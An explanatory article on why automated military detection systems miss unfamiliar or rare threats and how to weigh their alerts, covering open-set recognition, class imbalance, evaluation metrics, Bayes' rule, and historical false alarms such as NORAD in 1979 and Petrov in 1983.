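A classifier that must choose from a fixed list can also mistake a harmless object for a threat. If the list consists of car, lorry and rocket launcher, the classifier might well label a crop sprayer with its long arms folded as a launcher, with 94 per cent confidence. Whether an unfamiliar object causes a miss or a false alarm depends largely on which categories the designers included.

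Some detectors instead score each category separately, so an object unlike all of them can get low scores throughout. Many also treat everything that isn't of interest as background, so the robot counts as part of the road and no box appears around it on the screen. This may be worse for the guards than a wrong label, because an analyst who sees "motorcycle" can look at the picture and disagree.

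### Letting the system answer "unknown"

Researchers have developed three related methods for dealing with unfamiliar objects. Their names overlap in practice, and more than one method can sometimes use the same score.

Open-set recognition adds "unknown" to a classifier's possible answers. Developers train the classifier on the known categories as usual, but hold back some known examples. They then run the classifier on these examples and choose a cut-off score that most of them pass, say 95 per cent. In use, the system labels any object that scores below the cut-off "unknown" and sends it to a person. The method's main attraction is that it needs no examples of unknown objects. It does need accurate labels for the known ones, and people with time to look at whatever it rejects.

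Whether the system rejects the robot depends partly on which score the developers compare with the cut-off. If they use the top percentage and set the cut-off at 90, the system accepts the robot as a motorcycle. They could instead use the natural logarithm of the total before the division, a version of what researchers call the energy score. That score is ln(58.3), or about 4.1, for the first set of raw scores and about −5.9 for the second. A cut-off at 0 would accept the first object and reject the second, although both came out as 94 per cent motorcycle. This method helps when an object resembles nothing on the list, but not when the robot looks like a motorcycle from 300 metres in poor light.

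Out-of-distribution detection is a broader check of whether an image resembles the training data at all. The software converts each image into a long list of numbers, called features, so that similar images get similar lists. It stores the lists for the training images and measures how far a new image's list is from the nearest ones. If the distance is too great, it warns the user that the image is unfamiliar. The method is well suited to a fogged lens, a camera that someone has moved, or a change like the one in the Air Force test, where a warning might have led users to disregard the 90 per cent figure.

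But such a warning doesn't show whether the image contains a threat. After the first snowfall, the system might flag every image of the road, including those with only harmless traffic. It might not flag the robot, because a small object in an otherwise familiar scene may change the features very little. It would also fail to flag the bakery van with a bomb inside.

Anomaly detection can do without categories altogether. The staff record ordinary traffic for a few months, and the system learns the typical value of each thing it measures and how much that value varies. It then scores new vehicles by how far they depart from normal. For speed, a simple score is:

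anomaly score = (speed − average speed) / standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how much speeds usually vary, and a vehicle's score is the number of standard deviations between its speed and the average. If the average is 40 km/h and the standard deviation is 5 km/h, an ambulance passing at 60 km/h scores 4, which is very unusual, while a bakery van at 41 km/h scores 0.2.

Anomaly detection needs a stable record of normal life that contains no attackers. If a scout drove past every Tuesday while staff were recording, the system will classify his visits as normal. It can also detect departures only in the things people chose to measure. If it measures only speed, it can't distinguish an attacker's lorry parked legally two kilometres away from any other parked lorry. A system that also recorded how long vehicles stay, or whether their roofs open, might detect it, but someone would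 have to choose those measurements in advance.

### How often does "unknown" work?

In the May 2026 preprint *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns*, Chen, Xiao and Fang tested the hardest case, in which an unknown object closely resembles a known one. Using photographs of 200 kinds of bird, they trained a classifier on 100 kinds and withheld the other 100. The classifier used features from DINOv2, a general-purpose image model, and accepted a bird as known if the percentage it gave the most likely known kind passed a cut-off.

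It wrongly accepted 16.3 per cent of the photographs of unknown birds. Among the unknown birds it had scored with at least 0.9 confidence, it accepted 44.2 per cent. The second figure matters more when a military shows its analysts only the uncertain cases to save time, because nobody then reviews the confident mistakes.

More than half of the high-confidence unknowns failed the cut-off, so the cut-off must have been stricter than 0.9, and every accepted bird must have come from the high-confidence group. That group therefore contained about 37 per cent of all the unknown photographs (16.3 divided by 44.2). A user who trusted any answer above 90 per cent would have accepted the whole group.

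Unknown aircraft were harder to recognise as unknown from photographs. With 50 variants known and 50 hidden, the classifier accepted 31.1 per cent of the unknown aircraft, and 86.9 per cent of those it had scored at 0.9 or more. The energy score did worse at its usual cut-off, accepting 98.2 per cent of the high-confidence unknowns. Objects unlike anything in training were much easier to reject. When Chen and colleagues tested their own method on pictures of textures instead of birds or aircraft, it rejected nearly all of them.

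On the aircraft photographs, better recognition of known aircraft did not prevent confident errors about unknown ones. Chen and colleagues compared DINOv2 with ResNet50, an older image model. DINOv2 accepted and correctly named 49.5 per cent of known aircraft, compared with 10.1 per cent for ResNet50. But it also accepted 86.9 per cent of the unknown aircraft about which it was highly confident, compared with 48.4 per cent for ResNet50. These rates don't prove that DINOv2 made more mistakes in total, because each model was highly confident about a different set of photographs.

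The paper's own remedy is to check whether there is enough evidence to put the object in the winning category. The system would check whether the robot is close to the motorcycles in the training data, and closer to them than to the cars or lorries. It would also check whether most of the robot's nearest neighbours are motorcycles, and whether the robot is clearly nearer to the average motorcycle than to the average of any other category. Only the weakest of the four results counts, so a good result on one check can't make up for a bad one on another. The system combines this result with a measure of how poorly the object fits the known data as a whole.

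The table shows Chen and colleagues' results for the ordinary method, the same method with a stricter cut-off, and the new checks.

| Method | Known birds rejected | High-confidence unknown birds accepted | Known aircraft rejected | High-confidence unknown aircraft accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top percentage, usual cut-off | 23.8% | 44.2% | 47.5% | 86.9% |
| Top percentage, stricter cut-off | 41.1% | 26.1% | 69.8% | 32.6% |
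| New checks | 41.1% | 19.8% | 69.8% | 7.1% |

About two thirds of the fall from 86.9 to 7.1 per cent comes from being stricter with everything. The new checks account for the rest, from 32.6 to 7.1 per cent, which is still a large gain. As a result, however, the system rejects nearly 70 per cent of the aircraft it was trained to recognise. At the base, that would send 698 of every 1,000 familiar vehicles to an analyst as unknown, and the analyst would soon be as overloaded as before the software arrived.

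On a third, larger set of images, with 500 known categories, the new checks accepted 33.6 per cent of the high-confidence unknowns, against 36.0 per cent for the best existing method at the same strictness. The gain therefore varies a lot between sets of images. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't separate an unknown object from a known category if their features overlap completely. The best balance between the two kinds of evidence also depends on what the unknown objects look like, which nobody knows in advance.

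### From birds to radar and radio

These percentages are not estimates for a military system, because the benchmarks consist of ordinary photographs, usually with one clear subject, while a vehicle in drone footage may be a few dozen grainy pixels. A military developer would probably also adapt the whole image model to the task, whereas Chen and colleagues left theirs fixed and trained only a simple classifier on top. But a classifier for missile launchers, like one for birds, must still divide 100 per cent among the categories it knows, and it would have the same difficulty with close look-alikes.

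Radar is likely to cause more trouble. According to Zhou and colleagues, even a small change in viewing angle can alter which parts of a vehicle give the strongest echoes. Two images of the same tank may then differ greatly, while images of different vehicles become harder to tell apart. Models trained under standard conditions often do worse when the angle, the sensor or the vehicle's configuration changes. Any cut-off for recognising known vehicles is therefore a poor compromise, since one loose enough to accept a familiar tank from a new angle may also accept a vehicle the system has never seen. The survey also reports that results on older benchmarks such as MSTAR are close to the maximum, so a high score there is weak evidence of how well a system would handle a new vehicle in a cluttered street.

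Drone detectors that pick up radio signals face a similar problem, because they recognise a model of drone by the pattern of its control or video link. A home-made drone with a common radio part could be mistaken for a familiar commercial model, and an unusual but harmless transmitter could look like a drone. In Ukraine, both sides also fly drones that pilots steer through a fibre-optic cable, with no radio link. Open-set recognition can't help with these, because the detector receives no signal to label as unknown. The defenders need another sensor, such as a camera, a microphone or radar.

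The benchmarks also leave out deception, since the unknown birds were not disguised as known ones. An enemy can hide equipment, put out decoys or jam sensors, and has good reason to favour whatever the software confuses most easily. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Military Times that automatic targeting captures fewer than half of targets because they are camouflaged. That is one manufacturer's estimate, not a controlled test, but his company works at the front, and he considers the technology effective against uncamouflaged targets. An error rate measured on still, undisguised objects is therefore likely to be too optimistic.

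### Do vision-language models remove the problem?

Large vision-language models learn from huge numbers of images paired with text, so they aren't limited to a fixed list of categories. An analyst can search for "small tracked robot" even if nobody has labelled robots for that purpose. Some people conclude that missing categories are no longer a problem.

These models remove part of the problem. After the first attack by a lorry with an opening roof, staff could search for others the same day, without first collecting 10,000 labelled images. A model that produces free-form descriptions of scenes might even mention the unusual roof before any attack. This is an advantage over an ordinary classifier for objects that are common on the internet but absent from military archives.

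A model that matches images to text is less useful when nobody knows what to ask for. Commonly, the user supplies a list of names and the software works out which fits the image best. If it converts the matches to percentages with softmax, it divides the full 100 per cent among the listed names, so the robot can still be labelled 94 per cent motorcycle. Adding "something else" to the list gives the model another phrase to compare with the image, but doesn't test whether the other names fit.

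Naming an object is also different from recognising a threat, and adding categories doesn't help when a threat looks the same on camera as a harmless object. A model might describe the bakery van perfectly, down to the lettering on its side, and have no way to detect the bomb inside. The same could happen with a converted truck whose conversion is under a tarpaulin.

Training images from the internet include plenty of tanks on parade, but few radar images and presumably none of a weapon that its owners have kept secret. Zhou and colleagues warn that features learned from ordinary photographs may not capture what is distinctive about radar images. The DINOv2 result is consistent with this warning, since a powerful general model improved recognition but still made confident mistakes. That evidence is indirect because DINOv2 learns from images alone, and the newest vision-language models may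 well do better. A fair test would use military images taken after the model was trained, include objects that it can't have seen, and count how often it confidently misnames them.

A language model's place in the system also affects whether it can find the robot. CSIS cites a former Maven technology chief who said that language models can take in thousands of detections from computer-vision models and find patterns in them over time. A language model that works only from those detections can't find the robot if the detector has already treated it as part of the road. It might find the robot if it had the original video, but someone would have to decide to use the extra computing time on stretches of road where the detector had found nothing.

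## Why can a rare threat be scored as a negligible error?

Suppose the engineers do have examples, and they add a few hostile aircraft to the training data of an air-defence system. The system may still learn to ignore them. Training usually minimises the average error, as Engelke, Gnecco and Sabourin explain in *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026), and rare examples have little effect on an average. When the examples fall into two groups, that average is:

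average error = (hostile share × average error on hostile examples) + (harmless share × average error on harmless examples)

If 0.01 per cent of the examples are hostile and each wrong answer counts as an error of one, getting every hostile example wrong adds only 0.0001 to a system's average error. Getting 1 per cent of the harmless examples wrong adds about 0.01, a hundred times as much.

### One hundred thousand tracks

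A radar system follows 100,000 tracks, each a record of one object's movement, and ten of the objects are hostile. Software that flags nothing makes ten errors, so it is 99.99 per cent accurate. Better software finds eight of the ten but also flags 1 per cent of the harmless tracks, about 1,000 of them. Including its two misses, it makes about 1,002 errors and is about 99.0 per cent accurate, so anyone choosing by accuracy would pick the first software, which finds none of the hostile objects.

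The order reverses once a miss costs more than a false alarm:

total cost = (misses × cost of a miss) + (false alarms × cost of a false alarm)

Suppose a false alarm adds one penalty point and a miss adds 1,000. The software that flags nothing gets 10,000 points. The other gets 2,000 for its misses and 1,000 for its false alarms, or 3,000 in all. The penalty for a miss is invented, but it needn't be exact. The better software finds eight more hostile aircraft and raises 1,000 false alarms, so it has the lower total whenever the penalty for a miss is more than 125 times the penalty for a false alarm.

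Neural networks are commonly trained to reduce a logarithmic error rather than a plain count of wrong answers. The error is −ln(p), where p is the probability the system gave to the right answer. It penalises confident mistakes heavily, but its average can still be very low when hostile tracks are rare. An untrained system that gives every track a 50 per cent chance of being hostile has an average error of 0.693. If it learns only that one track in 10,000 is hostile, and gives every track that probability, the average falls to about 0.001. That is 99.85 per cent of the possible improvement, yet the system still can't tell a hostile aircraft from an airliner.

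Software also learns from examples in small batches. In batches of 256, the 100,000 tracks fill 391 batches, and at most ten of those contain a hostile track. A large network can eventually memorise the ten hostile tracks, but it may memorise an incidental feature of the recordings, such as the radar site they came from, and fail to recognise a new hostile track.

### Measures that break down

Accuracy is an easy target, and specialists usually prefer other measures. A popular one is the F1 score, which leaves out the harmless tracks that the system correctly ignored:

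F1 = (2 × hits) / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

The table adds two more imaginary systems to the example. One flags only one track, which is hostile. The other finds all ten hostile aircraft but also flags 10 per cent of the harmless tracks.

| Hostile aircraft found | False alarms | Accuracy | F1 | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 99.99% | 0 | 10,000 |
| 1 | 0 | 99.99% | 0.18 | 9,000 |
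| 8 | about 1,000 | 99.0% | 0.016 | about 3,000 |
| 10 | about 10,000 | 90.0% | 0.002 | about 10,000 |

A system that flags nothing scores zero on F1, so the metric does reveal that failure. But the system that finds one aircraft scores more than ten times as high as the system that finds eight. A team that tunes its software for F1 will therefore tend to raise the threshold until only the most obvious threats pass it.

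Nikolopoulos (2025), in *An Imbalance-Robust Evaluation Framework for Extreme Risk Forecasts*, measured this drift in simulations. He varied the event's frequency from one in 100 to one in a million and ran 2,000 trials at each setting. For a moderately good model, the threshold with the best F1 score rose from about 0.55 to 0.99 as events became rarer. The threshold with the best Matthews correlation coefficient, a measure many researchers recommend for unbalanced data, drifted almost identically.

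Another common measure, AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen threat scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless case. For a strong model in the simulations, it stayed between 0.996 and 1.000, which leaves little room to tell good systems from better ones, but small differences in that range still matter. Among 100,000 tracks, an AUC of 0.999 means about 100 harmless tracks rank above a typical hostile aircraft, while an AUC of 0.9999 means about ten do. An analyst with time to check the top 20 tracks would usually see the aircraft only in the second case.

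Nikolopoulos proposes a measure that doesn't depend on how rare the event is:

score = share of threats found / (α × false alarm rate + 1 − α)

The user sets α between 0 and 1, and a higher value penalises false alarms more. With α at 0.5, the system that finds eight aircraft scores 1.58 and the one that finds a single aircraft scores 0.2, which is the right order. But the system with 10,000 false alarms gets the highest score, 1.82, although its errors do as much harm as flagging nothing. The measure therefore depends on choosing α well, and someone still has to work out how much harm the errors do.

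Nikolopoulos concedes that if the penalties for errors are fixed, never raising an alarm can be the best policy for a rare enough event. If only one of the 100,000 tracks were hostile, flagging nothing would incur a penalty of 1,000 units, while using the software that finds 80 per cent of threats would incur about 1,200 on average. He argues, however, that in many fields a miss does more harm as the event becomes rarer. That may be true for a bank regulator, but it is less convincing for a military base, where a bomb does much the same damage whether attacks come every month or every ten years. His evidence comes from simulations and consumer credit data, so the arithmetic applies to air defence, but the argument that rarer events do more harm when missed may not.

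### Rare cases lost in cleaning

Developers can also discard rare examples before training starts. They clean their data to remove sensor faults and labeling mistakes, and a rare event can look much like one of these errors.

A common rule deletes any reading more than three standard deviations from the average. At the base, where vehicles average 40 km/h with a standard deviation of 5, it deletes everything below 25 or above 55. That removes a faulty reading of 400 km/h, but also the readings from a car bomb that accelerated to 70 and an ambulance that passed at 60, so the system doesn't learn that the car bomb was dangerous or that the ambulance was harmless.

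*Label Unbalance in High-frequency Trading* (2025), a finance paper that reviews methods for rare events, warns that software can mistake a very small cluster of rare examples for noise and discard it, or mistake noise for a rare class. A program that discards every group of fewer than five recordings, for example, will discard the base's two motorcycle attacks.

Wrong labels are harder to deal with, as a civilian example shows. *Learning to Annotate Delayed and False AEB Events* (Hao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes work at the Chinese carmaker Li Auto on records of automatic emergency braking (AEB). The car braked correctly in most of about 100,000 records. For every 50 correct records, there was about one in which it braked too late and one in which it braked for no reason. Engineers need these rare records most because they reveal faults.

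Experts had labelled the rare records carefully, but about 1 per cent of the records marked as correct braking were really late or needless braking. Because records marked as correct far outnumbered the rare events, that 1 per cent came to roughly 960 mislabelled rare events, against about 3,850 labelled correctly. The model was therefore trained to treat about a fifth of all the rare events as normal.

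To find these records, the team tracked how poorly the model fitted each example's label throughout training. They also deliberately mislabelled some known rare events and used the results to choose a cut-off. They then discarded about 0.75 per cent of the records marked as correct braking, and the model improved.

The team applied this cleaning only to the common class. A model often fits genuine rare events poorly because it has seen so few of them, so a military developer who used the same rule on every class could delete a real attack as a labelling mistake. Even in the common class, the rule could delete an unusual but harmless journey, which makes a false alarm more likely the next time a similar journey occurs.

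### The radar filters of 2023

A filter on a sensor can remove an object before there is any record to clean. Controllers at NORAD, the joint US and Canadian air-defence command, can set radar "velocity gates", which hide anything slower than a chosen speed. The Heritage Foundation (2024), a conservative US think tank, says that the radars can detect objects moving at 25 to 3,000 knots, and that controllers use the gates to clear cars, birds and weather from their screens.

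People, not a learned model, set these gates, but they had set up the system with particular threats in mind. Lieutenant General Pelletier of NORAD told Canada's defence committee that the command had cued its sensors to detect long-range aircraft and had worked on detecting cruise missiles, according to testimony published by openparliament.ca. The Chinese surveillance balloon that crossed North America in early 2023 was far slower. DefenseScoop's *Post-balloon saga, US defense leaders ‘know a lot more’* (2023) reports that NORAD's commander, General Glen VanHerck, put its speed at 20 or 30 knots.

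It isn't clear how much the gates contributed to missed balloons. NORAD's radars in Alaska did detect this one, after intelligence agencies had warned that it was coming. *Gen. Glen VanHerck, Commander, North American Aerospace Defense Command* (Erickson, 2023), a summary of a Pentagon briefing, reports that four earlier balloons approached or crossed the United States unnoticed at the time, but it doesn't attribute the failures to filters. The White House's *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre and National Security Council Coordinator* (2023) also cited the weak radar echo of some slow, high objects.

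After the balloon, NORAD adjusted the gates to show slower and smaller objects. Within days it detected three more objects, over Alaska, Canada and Lake Huron, and US fighters shot them down. Pelletier said the adjustment probably made these detections possible. VanHerck gave the same explanation in a briefing reproduced in *Melissa Dalton Assistant Secretary of Defense for Homeland Defense and Hemispheric Affairs* (Erickson, 2023), but added that operators were on heightened alert.

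The three objects were most likely balloons used for research, recreation or business, according to Biden's (2023) *Remarks on the United States Response to Unidentified Aerial Objects in North American Airspace*. He said there was no evidence of a sudden increase in the number of objects in the sky. The US Air Force secretary, Frank Kendall, told DefenseScoop that the more sensitive radars had detected "thousands of other objects". The three detections were false alarms as warnings of an attack, though Biden had also ordered the shootdowns because the objects might endanger airliners.

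A learned system connected to such a radar would have the same blind spot. If the archive held only objects that had passed the gate, it would contain few slow balloons, and no training method could recover the ones the gate had removed. One advantage of the gate over a learned model is that controllers can see the setting and change it from their consoles.

### Making rare errors count more

When the rare examples do remain in the training data, developers can increase their influence in several ways. One is cost weighting, which multiplies the error on each hostile example during training. With a weight of 1,000, the ten hostile tracks count as much as 10,000 harmless ones, so ignoring them no longer produces a negligible error.

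Weighting also changes what the scores mean. A track with a true chance of one in 1,000 of being hostile now scores about 0.5. If the staff flag everything above 0.5, they should expect around 1,000 false alarms for each hostile aircraft among the tracks just over the line. That ratio follows from how much worse a missed threat is assumed to be than a false alarm, but someone who reads the score as a 50 per cent chance will soon stop trusting the system. Weighting also magnifies labelling mistakes, because one bird mislabelled as hostile counts as much as 1,000 correctly labelled birds.

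Developers can instead leave training unchanged and weigh the harm of each kind of error afterwards, flagging a track when the expected harm of flagging it is lower than that of ignoring it. This is simpler, but it works only if the trained system already scores hostile tracks above harmless ones.

Focal loss, which researchers introduced in 2017 for finding objects in images, reduces the influence of examples that the system already gets right:

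focal error = (1 − p)^γ × −ln(p)

Here p is again the probability the system gives to the right answer, and γ is a setting, often 2. Suppose the system gives the right answer a probability of 0.99 on every harmless track but only 0.1 on every hostile one. With ordinary logarithmic error, the harmless tracks contribute about 1,005 to the total and the hostile ones 23, or about 2 per cent. With focal loss, the harmless tracks contribute about 0.1 and the hostile ones 18.7, or more than 99 per cent.

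However, focal loss gives more weight to every example the system gets wrong, including those with wrong labels. If 1 per cent of the "harmless" labels were wrong, about 1,000 tracks would be mislabelled, and they could easily outweigh the ten hostile ones.

### Changing the mix of examples

Resampling changes the training set. Undersampling, one form of it, discards common examples until the groups are closer in size. It is fast and takes little compute, but it can also discard rare harmless cases. If the archive has five recordings of foreign ambulances and the developers keep a random 1 per cent of harmless traffic, there is a 95 per cent chance that all five are discarded. The system may then flag the next foreign ambulance as a threat.

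Oversampling copies the rare examples or creates new ones. A common method, SMOTE, creates a new example partway between two real ones. Given a three-tonne van at 30 km/h and a nine-tonne lorry at 50 km/h, it might create a six-tonne vehicle at 40 km/h. If both originals carried bombs, the software labels the new example dangerous, even though it may look exactly like a builder's lorry.

In *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data*, King and Zeng (2001) developed a more careful version of undersampling for political scientists who study war. Each observation in their data was a pair of countries in one year since the Second World War. The pair was at war in only 1,042 of the 303,814 observations, or 0.34 per cent. Most of the rest were of little use for studying the causes of war, because pairs such as Burkina Faso and St Lucia have hardly any relationship.

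King and Zeng used logistic regression, a standard method for estimating the probability of an event. The information in an observation depends on p × (1 − p), where p is the estimated probability. A peaceful pair of countries with an estimated probability of war of 0.001 gives about 0.001, while a pair at war with an estimated probability of 0.1 gives 0.09, ninety times as much. King and Zeng therefore recommend keeping every war and a small random sample of the peaceful pairs. This can save up to 99 per cent of the cost of collecting data, which researchers can spend on measuring each case better. At the base, for example, weighing 1,000 harmless vans might be more informative than filming another 100,000.

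The sampling has to be fair, though. King and Zeng warn against comparing cancer patients from one hospital with healthy people from the whole country, because the two groups also differ in how readily they seek medical care. A military developer would make the same mistake by taking hostile tracks from night raids and harmless ones from daytime traffic, and the system might then learn to detect darkness rather than hostile activity.

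After resampling, the developers must correct for the base rate, the share of all cases that are real threats. They can do this by adjusting the odds, which are the chance of a threat divided by the chance of no threat:

corrected odds = model's odds × (real-world odds / training odds)

Suppose the training set has ten hostile tracks and 90 harmless ones, and the model gives a new track an 80 per cent chance of being hostile, or odds of 4 to 1. The odds of a track being hostile are 1 to 9 in the training set but 1 to 9,999 in reality. Multiplying the model's odds by the real odds and dividing by the training odds gives 0.0036, or a chance of about 0.36 per cent. Without this correction, an operator would think an attack was more than 200 times as likely as it is. The correction removes many false alarms at any fixed threshold, but it doesn't change the ranking of tracks, so it can't improve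 the system's ability to tell hostile tracks from harmless ones.

King and Zeng found that logistic regression also errs in the opposite direction: it tends to give rare events probabilities that are too small, even with thousands of observations. They offer a separate correction for this, but it applies to a fairly simple statistical model, and a neural network could be wrong in either direction.

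### What the remedies achieved on real data

Hao and colleagues compared several of these methods on the braking records. They set each one to find 90 per cent of the rare events and measured how many of its alerts were right. The table converts their results into false alarms for every 100 rare events found.

| Method | False alarms per 100 late-braking events found | False alarms per 100 needless-braking events found |
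|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 126 | 119 |
| Focal loss | 115 | 121 |
| SMOTE | 118 | 127 |
| EasyEnsemble, based on undersampling | 196 | 212 |
| Average of several models | 101 | 106 |
| The team's own method | 66 | 68 |

Most of the general remedies made little difference, and EasyEnsemble, which discards much of the common class, made the results much worse. ENN, a milder form of undersampling that removes only common examples that look more like another class, did slightly better than no remedy on late braking and about the same on needless braking. The team's method did better because it used knowledge of how the brakes work. For instance, the engineers imitated late braking by taking a record of correct braking and moving the car in front closer. The method also averaged several models and removed suspected labelling errors. Adding two artificial examples for each real one gave slightly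 worse results than adding one.

An air-defence team would find this hard to copy, because Li Auto's engineers knew the rules that trigger their own brakes, but nobody has the enemy's rules. The events the engineers treated as rare were also fairly common, with each type making up about one record in 52. If each type made up one record in 10,000 and the model's error rates stayed the same, its best result would worsen from 66 false alarms per 100 events found to about 13,000.

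### Extreme value methods

Some threats are rare because one measurement is extreme, such as a vehicle that stays parked near the base for far longer than any other. Extreme value theory estimates how likely such readings are, even beyond the largest one on record. It sets aside ordinary readings and fits a curve to those above a high cut-off, u:

P(reading above x, if above u) ≈ (1 + γ × (x − u) / σ)^(−1/γ)

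The number σ sets the scale, and γ (not the γ used in focal loss) sets how slowly the probability falls as readings get more extreme. Suppose 100 of 10,000 recorded vehicles stayed longer than an hour, and the fit gives σ = 30 minutes and γ = 0.2. By the formula, a vehicle that has stayed past an hour has about a one in 792 chance of staying eight hours. Because only one vehicle in 100 stays past an hour, the chance for any given vehicle is about one in 79,000. With 1,000 vehicles a day, an alert at eight hours should cause a false alarm about every 79 days, and staff can calculate this before they switch it on.

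But the estimate rests on only 100 vehicles and is very sensitive to γ. If γ were close to zero, the chance would be about one in 120 million, and the staff would expect one false alarm in more than 300 years. Engelke and colleagues stress that there is no information where there is no data, so any estimate there depends on assumptions. The main assumption here is that very long stays follow the same pattern as fairly long ones. That is reasonable for delivery drivers, but an attacker has other reasons for staying, and one who knows about the eight-hour alert can leave after seven hours.

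## When is it right to dismiss an unusual warning?

Operators can easily tolerate an alert for long-parked vehicles that goes off by mistake once every 79 days. Many systems raise false alarms far more often, and there is a serious case for dismissing most of their alerts.

The US missile warning system shows how strong the case for dismissing warnings can be. Its satellites look for the heat of rocket engines, but natural events in the atmosphere and on the ground can look much the same in infrared. When a signal needs explaining, duty officers at several command posts confer by "missile display conference". In their report *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, US senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) counted 3,703 routine conferences between January 1979 and June 1980, or about seven a day. Another 147 dealt with possible threats to North America. Only four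 alerts went up to a conference of more senior officers, and none reached the level that includes the president. None of the alerts in those 18 months came from a real attack, so dismissing them all would have been correct.

Checking harmless alerts also takes time. In the earlier example of 100,000 radar tracks, ten of them hostile, the better software finds eight hostile aircraft and raises about 1,000 false alarms. At two minutes per alert, checking them all takes nearly 34 hours, which is more than four people could do in a full shift.

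### The chance that an alert is real

Bayes' rule, a standard result in probability, gives the chance that a track is hostile once the software has flagged it:

P(hostile, if flagged) = P(flagged, if hostile) × P(hostile) / P(flagged)

One track in 10,000 is hostile. The software flags 80 per cent of hostile tracks and 1,008 of all 100,000 tracks, or about 1 per cent. The probability that a flagged track is hostile is therefore 0.8 × 0.0001 / 0.01008, or about 0.8 per cent. Counting gives the same result, since eight of the 1,008 alerts are real. This figure is easy to confuse with the 80 per cent of hostile tracks that the software flags.

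The rule is easier to use with odds:

odds after an alert = odds before × P(flagged, if hostile) / P(flagged, if harmless)

The software flags 80 per cent of hostile tracks and 1 per cent of harmless ones, so an alert multiplies the odds that a track is hostile by 80. That raises them from 1:9,999 to about 1:125, so the track is still very probably harmless.

Suppose an infrared camera has the same error rates as the radar software and makes unrelated mistakes. If the camera also flags the track, the odds that the track is hostile rise by another factor of 80, which brings the probability to about 39 per cent. If the camera does not flag it, the probability falls to about 0.16 per cent. But if both systems depend on the same faulty database, the second alert may add no evidence.

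### Looking and striking

Whether 0.8 per cent is enough to act on depends on what each mistake costs. If p is the chance that the alert is real, acting is better than ignoring it when:

p × cost of a miss > (1 − p) × cost of a false alarm

Rearranging this gives the threshold:

p > cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

If a miss does 1,000 times as much harm as a needless look, the threshold is a probability of 1/1,001, or about 0.1 per cent. The chance that the alert is real is well above that, so an analyst should look at it, even though it is almost certainly false.

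Firing a missile at the track requires a higher probability that it is hostile, because a false alarm could be an airliner full of people. If shooting down an airliner is as bad as missing an attacker, the threshold is 50 per cent. Even if missing an attacker were 100 times as bad, the threshold would be about 1 per cent, and the alert would still fall short of it. A crew that fired on every alert would shoot down about 1,000 harmless aircraft to stop eight hostile ones.

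A system that uses one threshold for both looking and striking therefore has a design error. With a threshold of 0.1 per cent it recommends attacks on airliners, and with one of 50 per cent it hides nearly every track that operators should look at. Other actions need thresholds in between. For example, if sending a fighter to identify the aircraft costs 20 times as much as a look, the threshold for sending it is about 2 per cent. Alerts from both the radar and the camera would justify sending the fighter but not firing.

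The formula should count only the harm that a check could prevent. If checking is so slow that it stops only one attack in ten, the harm counted for a miss falls from 1,000 to 100. The threshold for checking then rises to about 1 per cent, so the 0.8 per cent alert no longer justifies a check. A faster check could make the same alert worth pursuing.

Some precautions also carry risks that are easy to miss. RSIS's *AI and Military Decision-Making* (2026), a commentary from a Singapore school of international studies, notes that an opponent may read a defensive deployment as preparation for an attack. It suggests asking whether a response is visible, can be reversed, creates commitments or narrows later options. An analyst's second look at a recording carries little risk on any of these counts, unlike sending bombers into the air.

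### The test that looked like a war

On 9 November 1979, displays at NORAD's headquarters showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles heading for North America. Defense Secretary Harold Brown gave that number in a memo to President Carter, which William Odom forwarded with a covering note (Odom, 1979, *NORAD False Alarm*). Odom was the military assistant to Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, and had telephoned him at three in the morning with the news. According to a memoir quoted in the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), Odom first reported 250 missiles, then 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute away from calling the president when Odom rang again to say that other warning systems showed no launches.

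Staff doubted the attack because the satellites and radars were working normally and had detected nothing. Some command posts received sensor data directly as well as through NORAD's computers, so officers there noticed the mismatch within a minute. Brown wrote that it took less than six minutes to establish that the warning was false. The empty sensor displays were very strong evidence against an attack, since hundreds of missiles would almost certainly have appeared on at least one of them.

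The missiles were part of a simulated attack that had entered the live warning system during software testing. Newspapers reported that someone had loaded the wrong tape, an account the National Security Archive calls a distortion. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce the exact failure.

Ten fighters took off during the alarm, and so did the president's emergency command aircraft, without the president on board. Brown said that no nuclear forces went on higher alert, but *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) reports that missile crews received the warning and strapped themselves into their chairs. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, complained to Carter that the error was "fraught with a tremendous danger".

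Before the false alarms, NORAD asked for a separate computer for testing, but the request failed for lack of funds. Afterward, it built a separate test site. In *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), Congress's auditors at GAO said they expected the site to prevent a repeat. They also warned that sensors could still misread harmless launches, because no system can cover every exception.

The 1979 warning looked like the attack that the military expected because someone had written it to look that way. Software that scored warnings by their likeness to an expected attack would presumably have given it a very high score. A separate source of evidence showed that it was false.

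### Petrov's five missiles

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a siren sounded in a Soviet early-warning bunker south of Moscow. The screen showed one US missile launch, then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, recalled in a 2013 BBC interview that the system rated the alert's reliability as "highest". He told army headquarters that the system had malfunctioned, but he knew he was right only when 23 minutes had passed without an explosion.

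He had several reasons to doubt the alert. He believed that the United States would start a war with a massive attack, not five missiles. According to Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025), he also knew that the satellite system was new and relatively untested. The alert had passed 28 or 29 checks so easily that he became suspicious. Another group watching the US missile force told him it had detected nothing.

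Some of these reasons are better than others. A new system probably raises more false alarms, which is a reason to doubt its warning whatever the enemy plans to do. The other group's report is evidence against an attack only if its sensors could already have seen the missiles. Ground radars gave about 15 minutes' warning and the satellites about 30, so the radars would have shown nothing for about the first 15 minutes even in a real attack.

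The argument from the number of missiles is the riskiest. It led to the right conclusion that night, but it means dismissing a warning because the attack doesn't look like the one people expect. An enemy might have fired a few missiles to kill the Soviet leadership or blind Soviet radars. Russian commanders had to consider a similar possibility in 1995, when radar operators detected a single rocket off Norway. It was carrying instruments to study the northern lights, but it resembled a US Trident missile.

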